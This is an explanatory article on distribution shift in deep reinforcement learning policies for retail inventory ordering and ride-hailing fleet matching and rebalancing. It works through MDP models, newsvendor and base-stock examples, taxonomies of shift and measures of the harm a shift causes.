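# Distribution shift in deep reinforcement learning for inventory control and ride-hailing fleets

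## How learned policies manage stock and vehicle fleets

Inventory control means deciding how much stock to order and when. In ride-hailing, fleet control means deciding which car takes which rider and where the empty cars should go next. Both involve repeated decisions under uncertain demand, and each decision affects the stock levels or car locations the firm has to work with next. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to make such decisions by trial and error, usually in a simulator built from the firm's past records. The firm then uses the trained network to serve real customers, whose behaviour may differ from the records or may change later. Researchers call a difference between the process in training and the process in use a distribution shift. A network that fits one pattern of demand can order too little stock, or send cars to the wrong district, when demand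 follows another.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually model both problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A review on reinforcement learning methods for mobility on demand systems* (Chouaki, Hörl and Puchinger, 2025) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The state s is what the controller observes before it acts. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a) scores the step. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that helps to predict the future, so if a shop's demand depends on last month's sales, its state must include them.

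A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. The best policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number of at most 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The value V(s) of a state is the most that a controller can expect to collect from there on, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Dynamic programming solves this equation for every state at once. When there are too many states for that, DRL replaces the table of values with a neural network. *Deep reinforcement learning for inventory control* (Boute, Gijsbrechts and colleagues, 2022) explains that the network can represent the value of each action, the policy itself, or, in "actor-critic" methods, both a policy and a value function that guides its training. In all three cases, training uses the simulator's P, so a policy that solves the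 equation perfectly for that P may still perform poorly in a world with a different P.

### A shop that reorders one product

A simple example is a shop that sells one product and reorders it every Monday. Each order arrives L weeks later, a delay called the lead time. Customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere, so the shop has lost sales. Older papers often assume backordering, where customers wait for the next delivery, because it makes the mathematics easier. But *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which only about 17% of customers would put off a purchase when an item was out of stock.

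The MDP of Maggiar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, fits this shop. Its state contains the stock on the shelf, y₀; the deliveries due in one week, two weeks and so on, y₁ to y_(L−1); and the demand of recent weeks (a real shop sees only its sales once the shelf is empty). The action is the order quantity q. If customers want d units this week, the transition is:

next y₀ = max(y₀ − d, 0) + y₁

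Every other delivery moves one week closer, and q joins the end of the queue. The reward can be profit or, more simply, the negative of a weekly cost:

cost = b · max(d − y₀, 0) + h · max(y₀ − d, 0)

The underage cost b is the loss on each unit that a customer wanted and the shop lacked, and the overage cost h is the cost of each unit left over. Suppose the lead time is two weeks, b is 4 and h is 1. The shop has 30 units on the shelf and 20 due next Monday, and it orders 25 more. Customers want 35. The shop sells 30, loses 5 sales at a cost of 20, and starts the next week with 20 units on the shelf and 25 on the way. Those 25 units will arrive too late for this week's or next week's customers, so a good order depends on a forecast.

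Demand is the only random element in this model. It is an exogenous process, a part of the environment that the shop's orders do not influence.

### The newsvendor rule and the base-stock policy

The simplest version of the shop's problem has one period and no lead time. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning and cannot sell them the next day. One more paper saves b if demand turns out to exceed the stock y, and costs h if it does not. It pays to keep adding papers until the two expected amounts balance:

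b · P(D > y) = h · P(D ≤ y), so P(D ≤ y) = b / (b + h)

The vendor should therefore order the b/(b+h) quantile of demand. If b is 4 and h is 1, that is the 80th percentile, or 80 papers when demand is uniform between 0 and 100. Raising b to 9 makes it the 90th percentile. Because the rule depends on the upper part of the demand distribution, a forecast with the right average but the wrong spread can still give the wrong order.

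A base-stock policy carries the same idea over to many periods. The shop fixes a target S and each week orders whatever brings stock on hand plus stock on order up to it:

q = max(S − (stock on hand + stock on order), 0)

Today's order has to last through the week in which it arrives, so the standard formula sets S at the b/(b+h) quantile of total demand over L + 1 weeks. With full backordering, some base-stock policy is optimal, a result that Boute and colleagues trace to work from 1958. With lost sales, *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) states that base-stock policies are optimal when the lead time is zero or when the lost-sale cost grows without limit. Between these cases, it matters when stock arrives because customers will not wait, but the base-stock formula counts a unit three weeks away the same as a unit on the shelf.

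No simple formula gives the optimal order for the shop with lost sales and a lead time, and computing it soon becomes impractical because the number of states grows exponentially with the lead time. Boute and colleagues call exact methods cumbersome above a lead time of five periods and hopeless above ten. If the shelf and each delivery can hold 0 to 50 units, a lead time of ten gives 51¹⁰ combinations, more than 10¹⁷.

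DRL does fairly well on this problem in simulation. Maggiar and colleagues trained one network on 40,000 simulated products with stable demand and tested it on 100,000 others. With instant delivery, where the optimal rule is known from theory, the network came within 0.5% of the optimum, even though it received only the last 32 observations of demand and the optimal rule used the true distribution. They then trained a separate network for each lead time. These networks beat the base-stock policy by 0.79% at a lead time of two periods and by 5.68% at seven. That policy was a weak benchmark because they set S by the formula for customers who wait, which orders too much when customers leave. Against a tighter rule with a separate ceiling for each stage of the delivery queue, the margins fell to 0.29% and 3.79%.

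In the same experiments, for some combinations of stock and deliveries, the network ordered more when the shop already had more stock, which in theory should never happen. Maggiar and colleagues put this down partly to training, in which the simulated products clustered in a small region of the state space and the network had little experience of the rest. This does no harm while demand stays stable, but a change in demand could push the shop into those unfamiliar states.

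### A fleet that matches and rebalances

The second case is an operator with a few thousand cars in one city. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Li, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) divides the operator's work into several tasks, two of which matter here. Matching assigns cars to passengers. Rebalancing moves empty cars to areas where the operator expects more requests than the cars already there can serve. It is necessary because commuters ride downtown in the morning, and the cars would otherwise pile up there.

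Gammelli, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Network Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, cut the city into regions and time into short steps. The state lists the idle cars in each region, the cars that will soon become free, the current and forecast requests between each pair of regions, fares, trip costs, and a map of which regions adjoin. At each step the operator does the following:

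1. It matches idle cars to riders so as to maximise fares minus trip costs. Riders without a car leave the system.
2. The policy chooses the action, which is a desired share of the idle cars for every region.
3. A second optimisation finds the cheapest set of empty trips that produces this spread.

If ten idle cars stand 8, 1 and 1 in three regions and the policy outputs shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the operator moves two cars from the first region to the second and one to the third. Write xᵢⱼ for the cars that carry riders from region i to region j, zᵢⱼ for the empty ones, pᵢⱼ for the fare, cᵢⱼ for the cost of the trip and τᵢⱼ for its duration. The reward for one step is:

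Σ xᵢⱼ (pᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) − Σ zᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

The transition counts the idle cars mᵢ in each region, adding those that arrive and subtracting those that leave:

mᵢ(t+1) = mᵢ(t) + Σⱼ [xⱼᵢ(t − τⱼᵢ) + zⱼᵢ(t − τⱼᵢ)] − Σⱼ [xᵢⱼ(t) + zᵢⱼ(t)]

Rebalancing a fleet closely resembles stocking a shop. A rider who gives up is a lost sale, and the drive to another region acts as a lead time, so both tasks rely on guesses about future demand. Gammelli and colleagues also treat requests as exogenous, arriving at random at rates that vary over the day but do not depend on the fleet. They treat travel times as exogenous too, which is reasonable only while the fleet makes up a small part of the city's traffic.

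On trip records from the morning rush in New York, with 16 regions, their policy earned 1.6% less than an optimiser that had perfect foresight and followed the same three steps. Spreading the cars evenly earned 10.7% less. The policy earned about 4% less than an optimiser that had foresight but did not have to follow the three steps. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (Tresca, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, gives the gap as 4.3% in its results table and 1.6% in its text, probably because the two figures use different benchmarks. Either figure is good, but the policy's inputs included the true average request rates of the simulated city, a better forecast than any operator has.

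### Why operators train in simulators

Exact optimisation also becomes too slow for large fleet problems. Tresca and colleagues note that the number of decision variables rises with the square of the number of regions, multiplied by the number of time steps in the plan. A city of 400 regions has 160,000 origin–destination pairs for each step. The operator needs an answer within seconds, and a trained network gives one almost immediately.

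Training requires a lot of experience. Gammelli and colleagues ran 16,000 episodes; if each represented one morning rush, a real operator would need nearly 44 years to run them. Maggiar and colleagues replayed 100 periods for each of 40,000 products 1,000 times, a total of four billion product-periods. Early in training the network's decisions are close to random, and on a live system they would leave customers with empty shelves and long waits. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, an engineering post from July 2025, describes a need for caution when learning and experimenting on the live service, because the decisions affect how real people move and the algorithm therefore has to stay stable.

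Stock is easier to simulate than a ride-hailing market. In *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) point out that if orders do not influence demand, a firm can backtest any other policy by computing what it would have earned on last year's demand. Because stock levels and costs follow known, smooth equations, their training method can calculate how a small change in each of the neural network's weights would have changed the total cost, and adjust the weights accordingly. Uber says that network effects and drifting behaviour make its marketplace hard to simulate, so it learns from records of completed trips and idle time instead.

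### Commercial use and a mixed record

Both kinds of system are in commercial use. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of October 2025 DRL managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba sells on its Tmall platform, and that Amazon has adopted a related method. Uber uses a learned value function in more than 400 cities to help rank possible matches, but the function does not dispatch cars by itself. Lyft's *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* describes tests of a learning algorithm for matching in most of the company's markets.

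In *AI in Inventory Management*, Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2026) describe the practical results of deep reinforcement learning (DRL) in inventory control as mixed, partly because it is hard to tune. Results can vary widely with settings chosen before training, such as the size of each update to the network. Alvo and colleagues took the results of an earlier study by the same four researchers, *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, and compared them with the known optimum on six small lost-sales problems. The study's best DRL policies, found after trying about 250 combinations of settings for each problem, cost 3.0% to 6.7% more than the optimum, while a base-stock rule with a cap on each order stayed within 1.7%. Alvo and colleagues' own method stayed within 0.25% on every run, across all 12 combinations of settings they tried. This is evidence against general-purpose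 algorithms more than against DRL itself, though these were textbook problems in which demand followed one fixed distribution.

Xie and colleagues add that the orders from such algorithms are hard for people to interpret. They instead have the network output the target S, which the base-stock formula turns into an order. This also shortened the tuning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that two common algorithms had needed 17 and 32 combinations of settings to outperform a rival method of the kind that Alvo and colleagues use. With the base-stock form, they needed 11 and 7. This sensitivity to settings makes distribution shift harder to study, because when a policy loses money in a changed market, part of the loss may be due to poor tuning.

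## What counts as distribution shift in a control problem

A policy faces a distribution shift when the MDP in which it trained differs from the MDP in which it now works. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact by writing out a single step of control. The environment is in state s, the controller receives an observation o, an action a follows, the state becomes s′ and a reward r arrives. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

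p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

For a fixed policy, a shift is any difference in this joint distribution between two situations, and it can arise only if at least one of the mechanisms behind the factors has changed. Researchers call this out-of-distribution generalisation when the change happens between training and use, and non-stationarity when it happens during use. They often study the two separately, although both can involve a change in the same factor, such as a supplier's lead time doubling.

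### The components that can differ

For stock and fleets it helps to split the transition factor. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) studies MDPs whose state has an exogenous part, here called ξ, and a part x that the controller's actions influence. In the simplest case:

p(x′, ξ′ | x, ξ, a) = p(ξ′ | ξ) · p(x′ | x, ξ′, a)

In the shop, x is the stock and ξ is demand. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives this case as a standard example. If demand jumps, p(ξ′ | ξ) changes but the stock equation does not. With this split, six components can differ.

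| Component | Inventory example | Fleet example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A new warehouse opens empty; in training it always opened full | Cars start the day at one charging depot; in training they started all over the city |
| Exogenous process | Weekly demand for a product doubles | A large employer moves, and morning requests point to another district |
| Transitions | Deliveries that took two weeks take four | Trips that took 10 minutes take 20 |
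| Observations | In training the policy saw demand; in use it sees only sales | In training it saw the true request rates; in use it sees a forecast |
| Executed actions | The purchasing software starts to round orders up to full pallets | Drivers decline a third of the moves that the policy requests |
| Reward | Warehouse rent rises, and with it the overage cost h | The city introduces a fee for driving empty |

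The boundary between the exogenous process and the transitions depends on how the modeller defines the state. Gammelli and colleagues treat travel times as exogenous, so roadworks would change the exogenous process in their model. The initial state matters most in systems that restart often, such as a fleet that begins again every morning. It matters less for a shop that opens with empty shelves, because the shop has normal stock after a few deliveries.

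Taxonomies disagree on how to classify a difference between the action a policy chooses and the action carried out. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, sort the causes of failed transfer from simulator to reality into gaps in observation, action, transition and reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same scheme to software agents built on large general-purpose models. Both put delayed or imperfect execution under the action gap. In the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues, the factor p(a | s, o) shifts only when the implementation of the policy changes, for example when engineers store the network's outputs at lower precision. Noise that enters after the policy has chosen an action counts as a change in transitions. A driver's refusal is therefore an action gap in the first scheme and a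 transition shift in the second. An operator does better to treat refusals as a separate category, because the logs contain both the instruction and what the driver did.

A reward can also be wrong from the first day. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a robotics example in which a simulator rewards an insertion because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. An inventory simulator has a comparable flaw if its underage cost b covers the margin on a lost sale but not the loss of customers who never come back.

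Some evidence suggests that how badly a policy does depends on which component changes. Wibowo and colleagues report figures from a robotics benchmark in which a policy for a simulated runner scored 5,751 without noise. Noise in its observations cut the score to 901, while noise with the same standard deviation in its actions cut it to 3,790. The comparison is rough because equal noise may not disturb observations and actions equally, but the group's own grid-world tests also found that no algorithm did best under changes to every component. They also looked at 11 studies of robust or adaptive methods, chosen as illustrations, and found none that had tested a change in observations or in policy implementation. This omission matters for inventory control, where going from observing demand to observing only sales is a change in observations.

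### Variation that the training data already contains

Demand can vary without its distribution shifting. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The controller's observations change each time, but there is no shift until someone replaces the rule. A newsvendor whose daily demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 should expect demand above 150 on about two days a year. One such day is weak evidence of a shift, but ten in a row would be overwhelming evidence.

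The data can also stay the same while the process changes. A shop that receives 30 units a week and always sells out will record sales of 30 whether its customers want 35 or 60. This is why Wibowo and colleagues define a shift by the mechanism that generates the data rather than by how the data look. They acknowledge the drawback that nobody yet has a general method for identifying from the data which component changed.

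Seasons are the hard case, and the literature disagrees about them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that deployed systems should never stop learning, list daily and seasonal cycles among the changes that make continual learning necessary. By Wibowo and colleagues' definition, a cycle that repeats under a fixed rule is no shift at all. Whether it is one for a particular policy depends on its training records and on its state. Suppose that demand doubles every December:

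- If the records cover several Decembers and the state includes the date, the policy can learn to stock up in November. December then brings no shift.
- If the records run from January to September, December is missing from training. The policy meets a shift, even though the world is doing what it does every year.
- If the records cover December but the state leaves out the date, the policy cannot tell the months apart and will run short each year. The process has not changed. The fault lies in the state, and retraining on newer records will not cure it.

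Distribution shift can occur even when the environment hasn't changed, because the training data may omit rare events. If a flood closes a port once in 20 years and the simulator replays three years without one, the simulated chance of a flood is zero.

### A changed world or a wrong simulator

The flood and the missing December are shifts without any change in the world. To separate the two sources, let P_sim be the transition rule in the simulator, P_past the real rule while the firm collected its records, and P_use the real rule now. Then:

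P_use − P_sim = (P_use − P_past) + (P_past − P_sim)

The difference between P_use and P_past is change in the world. The difference between P_past and P_sim is simulator error, also called the sim-to-real gap. Da and colleagues instead use "sim-to-real gap" for the resulting loss of performance.

*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) distinguishes simulators that have the right structure but wrong parameters from those that leave out part of the state. For example, an inventory simulator with average demand set 20% too low has wrong parameters, while one that omits promotions is missing part of the state, which no adjustment to average demand can fix. The paper argues that when part of the state is missing, the history of observations has to substitute for it. For instance, a run of high sales may reveal a promotion.

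Behdin and colleagues treat the two sources as one. Their account of the sim-to-real gap includes both friction that engineers measured wrongly and robot parts that wear out later. The distinction matters little for their purpose, since they want the policy to keep learning in both cases, but it matters to a firm choosing a remedy. New records help if customers have changed, but not if the simulator uses sales as the measure of demand, because the new records contain the same mistake.

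*Physical AI* recommends testing a robot simulator by replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the real machine, then comparing the responses. A shop can test its inventory simulator in the same way, by feeding in last year's orders and sales and checking whether the simulated stock matches the recorded stock. Because the test uses only last year's data, later changes cannot explain a mismatch. A match is less conclusive, since a new policy may create situations that the old orders never did.

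In the hardest cases, the two sources of shift cancel. Suppose a simulator built from sales puts a newsvendor's mean demand at 100 papers when customers want 120. With b = 9, h = 1 and a standard deviation of 20, the resulting order costs about 60 a day, while the right order would cost 35. If mean demand later falls to 100, the cost drops to 35 and the policy looks perfect, even though the simulator was wrong and demand has changed.

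### Changes that the policy itself causes

The environment can also change because a firm replaced one policy with another. *Performative Prediction* (2020) developed the theory for predictions that alter the outcomes they predict, and Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to control. They write the environment as M(π), because both its transitions and its rewards may depend on the deployed policy π. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. It is "performatively optimal" if no other policy would earn more once the environment had reacted to that other policy.

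The two can differ even in a tiny problem. Mandal and colleagues take one state and two actions, a and b, and let θ be the share of the time that the policy chooses a. Action a pays ½ − εθ and action b pays ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. One could read a as sending a car to the suburbs and b as keeping it downtown, where regular suburban service wins riders who later book downtown trips. Whatever θ is, b pays at least as much as a, so retraining on observed rewards leads to θ = 0 and an average reward of ½. But the average reward for a given θ is

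θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ)

and this is highest at θ = ¼, where it equals ½ + ε/8. Retraining settles on a stable policy and gives up the extra ε/8, because the data never show what a contributes to b.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment reacts smoothly and the objective penalizes concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99, so it would outweigh the reward unless the environment barely reacts. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that earlier methods all aimed at stable policies, which may be suboptimal.

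Drivers react to changes in what they earn. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* examines what happened after Uber raised fares. Drivers at first earned more per hour, so they worked longer. Riders booked less at the higher fare, and drivers spent a smaller share of their time with a passenger. After roughly two months, hourly earnings were back near the old rate. A two-week trial would have recorded only the initial gain. A matching or rebalancing policy could set off the same adjustment if it changes what drivers earn. Drivers can respond faster to bonuses. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) describes how bonus maps draw nearby drivers into a zone and bring in people who were offline or driving for a competitor.

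A retailer's orders can change its supplier's lead time. *Coordinating lead times and safety stocks under autocorrelated demand* (Boute, Disney and colleagues, 2014) studies this effect for a supplier that has limited capacity and makes each order on request. A policy trained with a fixed two-week lead time may lengthen that lead time by ordering in large, irregular batches. Demand can similarly stop being exogenous when the policy sets prices. Maggiar and colleagues count a product's price as exogenous only if the policy doesn't set it.

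Not every change caused by a policy's actions is a distribution shift. Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft's matching as a case of "action-induced" change, because assigning a driver to a rider moves the driver and alters later matches. If the state records where the cars are, this is an ordinary transition that the simulator already contains. A policy-induced shift occurs when drivers learn that the new policy favours the airport and begin to wait there, and the simulator does not model this response. If the modeller adds it, the same behaviour no longer counts as a shift.

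A firm can try to tell whether a shift came from its new policy or from outside by keeping the old policy in some cities. A change that also appears in those cities probably came from outside. The comparison becomes less reliable as more drivers or suppliers serve both groups of cities.

### A newsvendor whose demand moves

The newsvendor's problem is small enough to calculate the harm exactly. Demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the underage cost b is 9 and the overage cost h is 1. The best order is the 90th percentile, 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 125.6 papers. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, q is the order and z = (q − μ)/σ, then

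expected shortage = σ · [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]
expected surplus = expected shortage + q − μ

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The expected cost is nine times the shortage plus the surplus, which comes to about 35.

If mean demand rises to 150 while the order stays at 125.6, the expected shortage is 25.4 papers and the expected surplus is 1.1, so the cost is about 230. If the mean falls to 50 instead, there is almost no shortage, but the surplus is 75.6 papers, which costs about 76. A policy retrained on the new demand would order 175.6 papers in the first case and 75.6 in the second, and the cost would again be about 35 in both. The fixed order therefore costs 195 more per day than the retrained policy after the rise and 41 more after the fall.

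The ratio is nearly five to one, rather than nine to one, because the original order included 25.6 extra papers, which cover part of a rise in demand and add to the surplus after a fall.

A rise of 50 in demand and a fall of 50 are equally large by the usual measures of shift. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) measures instability in a newsvendor's demand by the number of times the distribution switches or by the total variation between successive distributions. *Beyond IID* (2022) assumes that past demand came from distributions within some distance ε of the future one. Predicting the harm from a shift also requires knowing its direction and the costs.

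A newsvendor can correct the order the next morning, but a shop with a two-week lead time will still receive the orders already on their way. After a fall in demand, it may carry the surplus for weeks.

### Three measures of harm

The simplest measure is the raw fall in reward. Da and colleagues define it for a policy π as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ is the same score, computed once in the simulator and once in reality. It is easy to compute, but it also picks up changes in how hard the problem is. The gap to a policy trained on the shifted process removes that effect. *Beyond IID* uses the ideal version, an oracle that knows the future distribution, and *Learning When to Restart* adds up such gaps over time as "dynamic regret". In practice the retrained policy may exist only in hindsight, and if it is a neural network, poor tuning can make the gap look smaller than it is. The gap to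 a simple rule that nobody fitted to a distribution answers a more practical question, which is whether the firm would do better to switch the policy off.

For the newsvendor, one such rule is to order as many papers as customers wanted yesterday. This requires knowing yesterday's demand, not just sales. The table gives the expected daily cost once the new demand has lasted a day.

| Daily demand | Order stays at 125.6 | Retrained order | Yesterday's demand |
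|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, s.d. 20 (as in training) | 35 | 35 | 113 |
| Mean 150, s.d. 20 | 230 | 35 | 113 |
| Mean 50, s.d. 20 | 76 | 35 | 113 |
| Mean 100, s.d. 40 | 89 | 70 | 226 |
| Mean 100, s.d. 10 | 26 | 18 | 56 |

When the standard deviation falls to 10, the vendor's cost drops from 35 to 26, which is a gain on the raw measure. But the order is now wrong, and retraining would save another 8. When the standard deviation doubles, the cost rises by 54. Only about 19 of that is due to the old order, and the rest arises because demand is harder to serve whatever the vendor orders. After the mean falls to 50, the old order costs 41 more than a retrained one and still beats yesterday's demand by 37.

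That last conclusion depends on a weak rule. Ordering yesterday's demand plus 36 papers would cost about 50, far less than the old order. But the right number of extra papers depends on the standard deviation, so someone still has to fit it.

The same conflicts appear in a larger experiment. In *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control*, Leng, Long and colleagues (2026) simulated stations where drivers of electric cars swap empty batteries for charged ones. They fitted several policies to 48 past changes in demand, froze them and then altered the demand. The policies came from dynamic programming and simpler rules rather than DRL, but freezing them raises the same measurement problem. Demand in the original process tended to stay near its latest value. Conditional DP used that fact, while IID DP ignored it and pooled all past demand. Rolling CE used the latest demand as its forecast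 and required no fitting.

When demand stopped depending on its latest value, the average cost of Conditional DP fell from 891.2 to 876.4 per period. That matched the cost of Rolling CE, an unfitted rule that had been 13.9 cheaper before the shift. But Conditional DP was still well short of what was possible. IID DP, fitted to the same outdated history, cost only 848.9 after the shift, and a policy fitted to the new demand would probably have cost even less.

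In another test, Leng and colleagues made demand much less dispersed. The cost of Conditional DP fell by 50, to 841.1, but the cost of Rolling CE fell further, to 812.3, widening the gap between them from 13.9 to 28.8.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the "generalisation gap" as performance in training minus performance in testing. It suggests that researchers comparing algorithms may prefer one with a small gap even if another scores higher in the test, because its results in a new setting should be easier to predict. That preference is reasonable when the new setting is unknown, but for an operator who knows the test resembles the market, a policy that earns 100 in training and 80 in use is better than one that earns 75 and 70, despite its larger gap.

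The choice of metric can also change which policy looks better under a shift. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained DRL policies to add and remove copies of a cloud service as its traffic changed, and compared them with a standard rule that aims to keep the processors 70% busy. Under the training traffic, which varied randomly, policies trained with the common algorithm PPO missed the service target 12.6 times per run on average, against 10.8 for the rule. Under bursty traffic that they had not trained on, they missed it 13.7 times and the rule 30.0 times. PPO went from slightly worse than the rule to much better while its own average barely changed, though its five training runs varied widely. But PPO was also about 12% more expensive than the rule under the training traffic and 24% more expensive under the bursty traffic.

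## Unforeseen changes in customer demand for goods

In mid-March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, Americans emptied shop shelves of toilet paper, wipes and eggs. Instacart, a delivery service whose workers pick groceries in other companies' stores, used a model to predict which items they would find. The engineers' score for the model fell from 93% to 61%, as Vanian reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The model had learned from several weeks of records in which people bought toilet paper only occasionally. The engineers cut the training data to at most the last ten days and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the score had risen to about 85%.

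The Instacart case is old and did not involve DRL. The company used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict the probability that each item was available, not to order stock. Stores were also short of deliveries and staff, so the jump in demand was only part of the cause. According to Instacart, such models respond slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many new observations. In the meantime, the company could change the minimum probability at which it offered an item for sale. A policy that orders stock has a further difficulty because its mistakes reach the shop only after the lead time and change the stock levels on which it must base its next order.

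### A lasting change in the level of demand

Suppose a shop has a two-week lead time and weekly demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and that b is 9 and h is 1. Under the standard formula, its base-stock target must cover three weeks of demand, so it is 300 + 1.28 × 20√3, or about 344 units. Suppose also that a network has learned this rule exactly and that its only inputs are the stock on the shelf and the stock on order. In a typical week, the shop starts with 144 units on the shelf, sells 100 and has 44 left.

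Then demand jumps to 150 units a week and stays there (at exactly 150, to keep the arithmetic short). In the first week the shop sells 144 units and loses 6 sales. In each of the next two weeks it receives the 100 units it had already ordered and loses 50 sales, whatever it orders now. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) describes this as the central difficulty of lead times, because decisions made under past demand determine the stock available to today's customers.

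This policy never recovers from the change, whereas one that took account of it would recover in week four. A base-stock rule orders whatever the shop sold in the previous week, and its inputs don't include customers who left empty-handed. Before each order, stock and deliveries total either 200 or 244 units, and both values occurred in the network's training. With a target of 344, the shop can sell at most 344/3 units a week on average, or about 115, so it loses 35 sales a week indefinitely.

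The table compares this policy with one whose target is three times average demand over the last four weeks, plus the same buffer of 44 units.

| Week | Rise to 150, fixed target | Rise to 150, target follows demand | Fall to 50, fixed target | Fall to 50, target follows demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 lost | 6 lost | 94 left | 94 left |
| 2 | 50 lost | 50 lost | 144 left | 144 left |
| 3 | 50 lost | 50 lost | 194 left | 194 left |
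| 4 | 6 lost | 32 left | 194 left | 157 left |
| 5 | 50 lost | 19 left | 194 left | 119 left |
| 6 | 50 lost | 7 left | 194 left | 82 left |
| 7 | 6 lost | 44 left | 194 left | 44 left |

The two policies do equally badly for the first three weeks. If demand has risen, the second policy then stops losing sales, but its buffer is only 7 units, so an ordinary random swing in demand would empty the shelf again. The second policy also needs to observe demand, but a shop that records only its sales would log 144, 100 and 100 units in the first three weeks and would detect much less of the change.

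### Outside the training range

After demand falls to 50, the total of stock and deliveries before each order is 294 units. In training, a total that high occurred about once every three simulated years. The table is calculated as if the network still applies the base-stock rule at such totals, but a real network may not.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain that the outermost piece continues indefinitely beyond the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that, for two-layer networks under idealised training, the output quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin once the inputs leave the training range.

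Straight lines suit inventory control better than many other tasks because the base-stock rule, max(S − total stock, 0), consists of two straight pieces, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. Rocha and colleagues note that these networks learn linear relationships that hold outside the training range if the training data is diverse enough. However, very few examples may determine the slope of the last piece. Suppose the network follows the rule up to a total stock of 284 units, where it correctly orders 60, and its output is flat from there on. It will then order 60 units a week while the shop sells 50, so the stock will grow by 10 units every week without limit. An upward slope would be even worse, and Maggiar and colleagues found some in their trained networks even under stable demand.

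A rise and a fall in demand can make the same network fail in different ways. If a policy receives only stock levels, its inputs stay within the range seen in training after demand rises, so it still follows the rule it learned, but that rule no longer suits the demand. After demand falls, stock levels move outside that range, and the network may no longer follow the rule it learned.

### Changes in spread, timing and dependence

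Demand can also become more variable while its average stays the same. If the weekly standard deviation doubles to 40, the right target rises from 344 to 389, because the buffer has to double. The old target now covers three weeks of demand 74% of the time instead of 90%. A policy that follows average demand won't respond to this change. Single weeks with demand of 160 or 40 fall outside the trained range, and a network that reacts to the latest week may swing its orders up and down in response to noise.

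The timing of demand can change even when the yearly total does not. Suppose that demand normally reaches 300 units in one holiday week, and that the policy has learned to use the date to have 200 extra units arrive for it. If the rush comes two weeks early, the shop has only 144 units on the shelf and loses 156 sales. The extra stock still arrives on schedule, but demand that week is ordinary, so 200 units are left at the end of it. The training data included these dates and stock levels, but not in combination with this demand.

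The fourth kind of change, and the easiest to miss, is in how well one period's demand predicts the next. Suppose a newsvendor's mean daily demand stays at 100 papers and its standard deviation at 20, with a correlation of 0.8 between one day and the next. After a day with demand of 150, a policy that uses the correlation forecasts 140 papers and needs a buffer of only 15, and it costs about 21 a day. A policy that ignores the correlation always orders 125.6 papers and costs 35 a day.

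If the correlation drops to zero, the mean and spread of demand stay the same, and so does the range of values the network receives. But yesterday's demand no longer helps predict today's. The first policy still adjusts its orders to yesterday's demand, which saved 14 a day compared with the second policy before the shift. It now costs about 59 a day, while the second still costs 35.

### What a policy can learn from recent demand

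Data on recent demand therefore help when average demand changes, but can do harm when demand stops depending on its past values. Whether a network uses these data depends on its training. If demand in training always varied around the same mean of 100, last week's demand carried no information about next week's, so training did not reward reacting to it. The networks that Maggiar and colleagues trained on 40,000 products had to react to recent demand, because they could infer how well a product sold only from its recent history.

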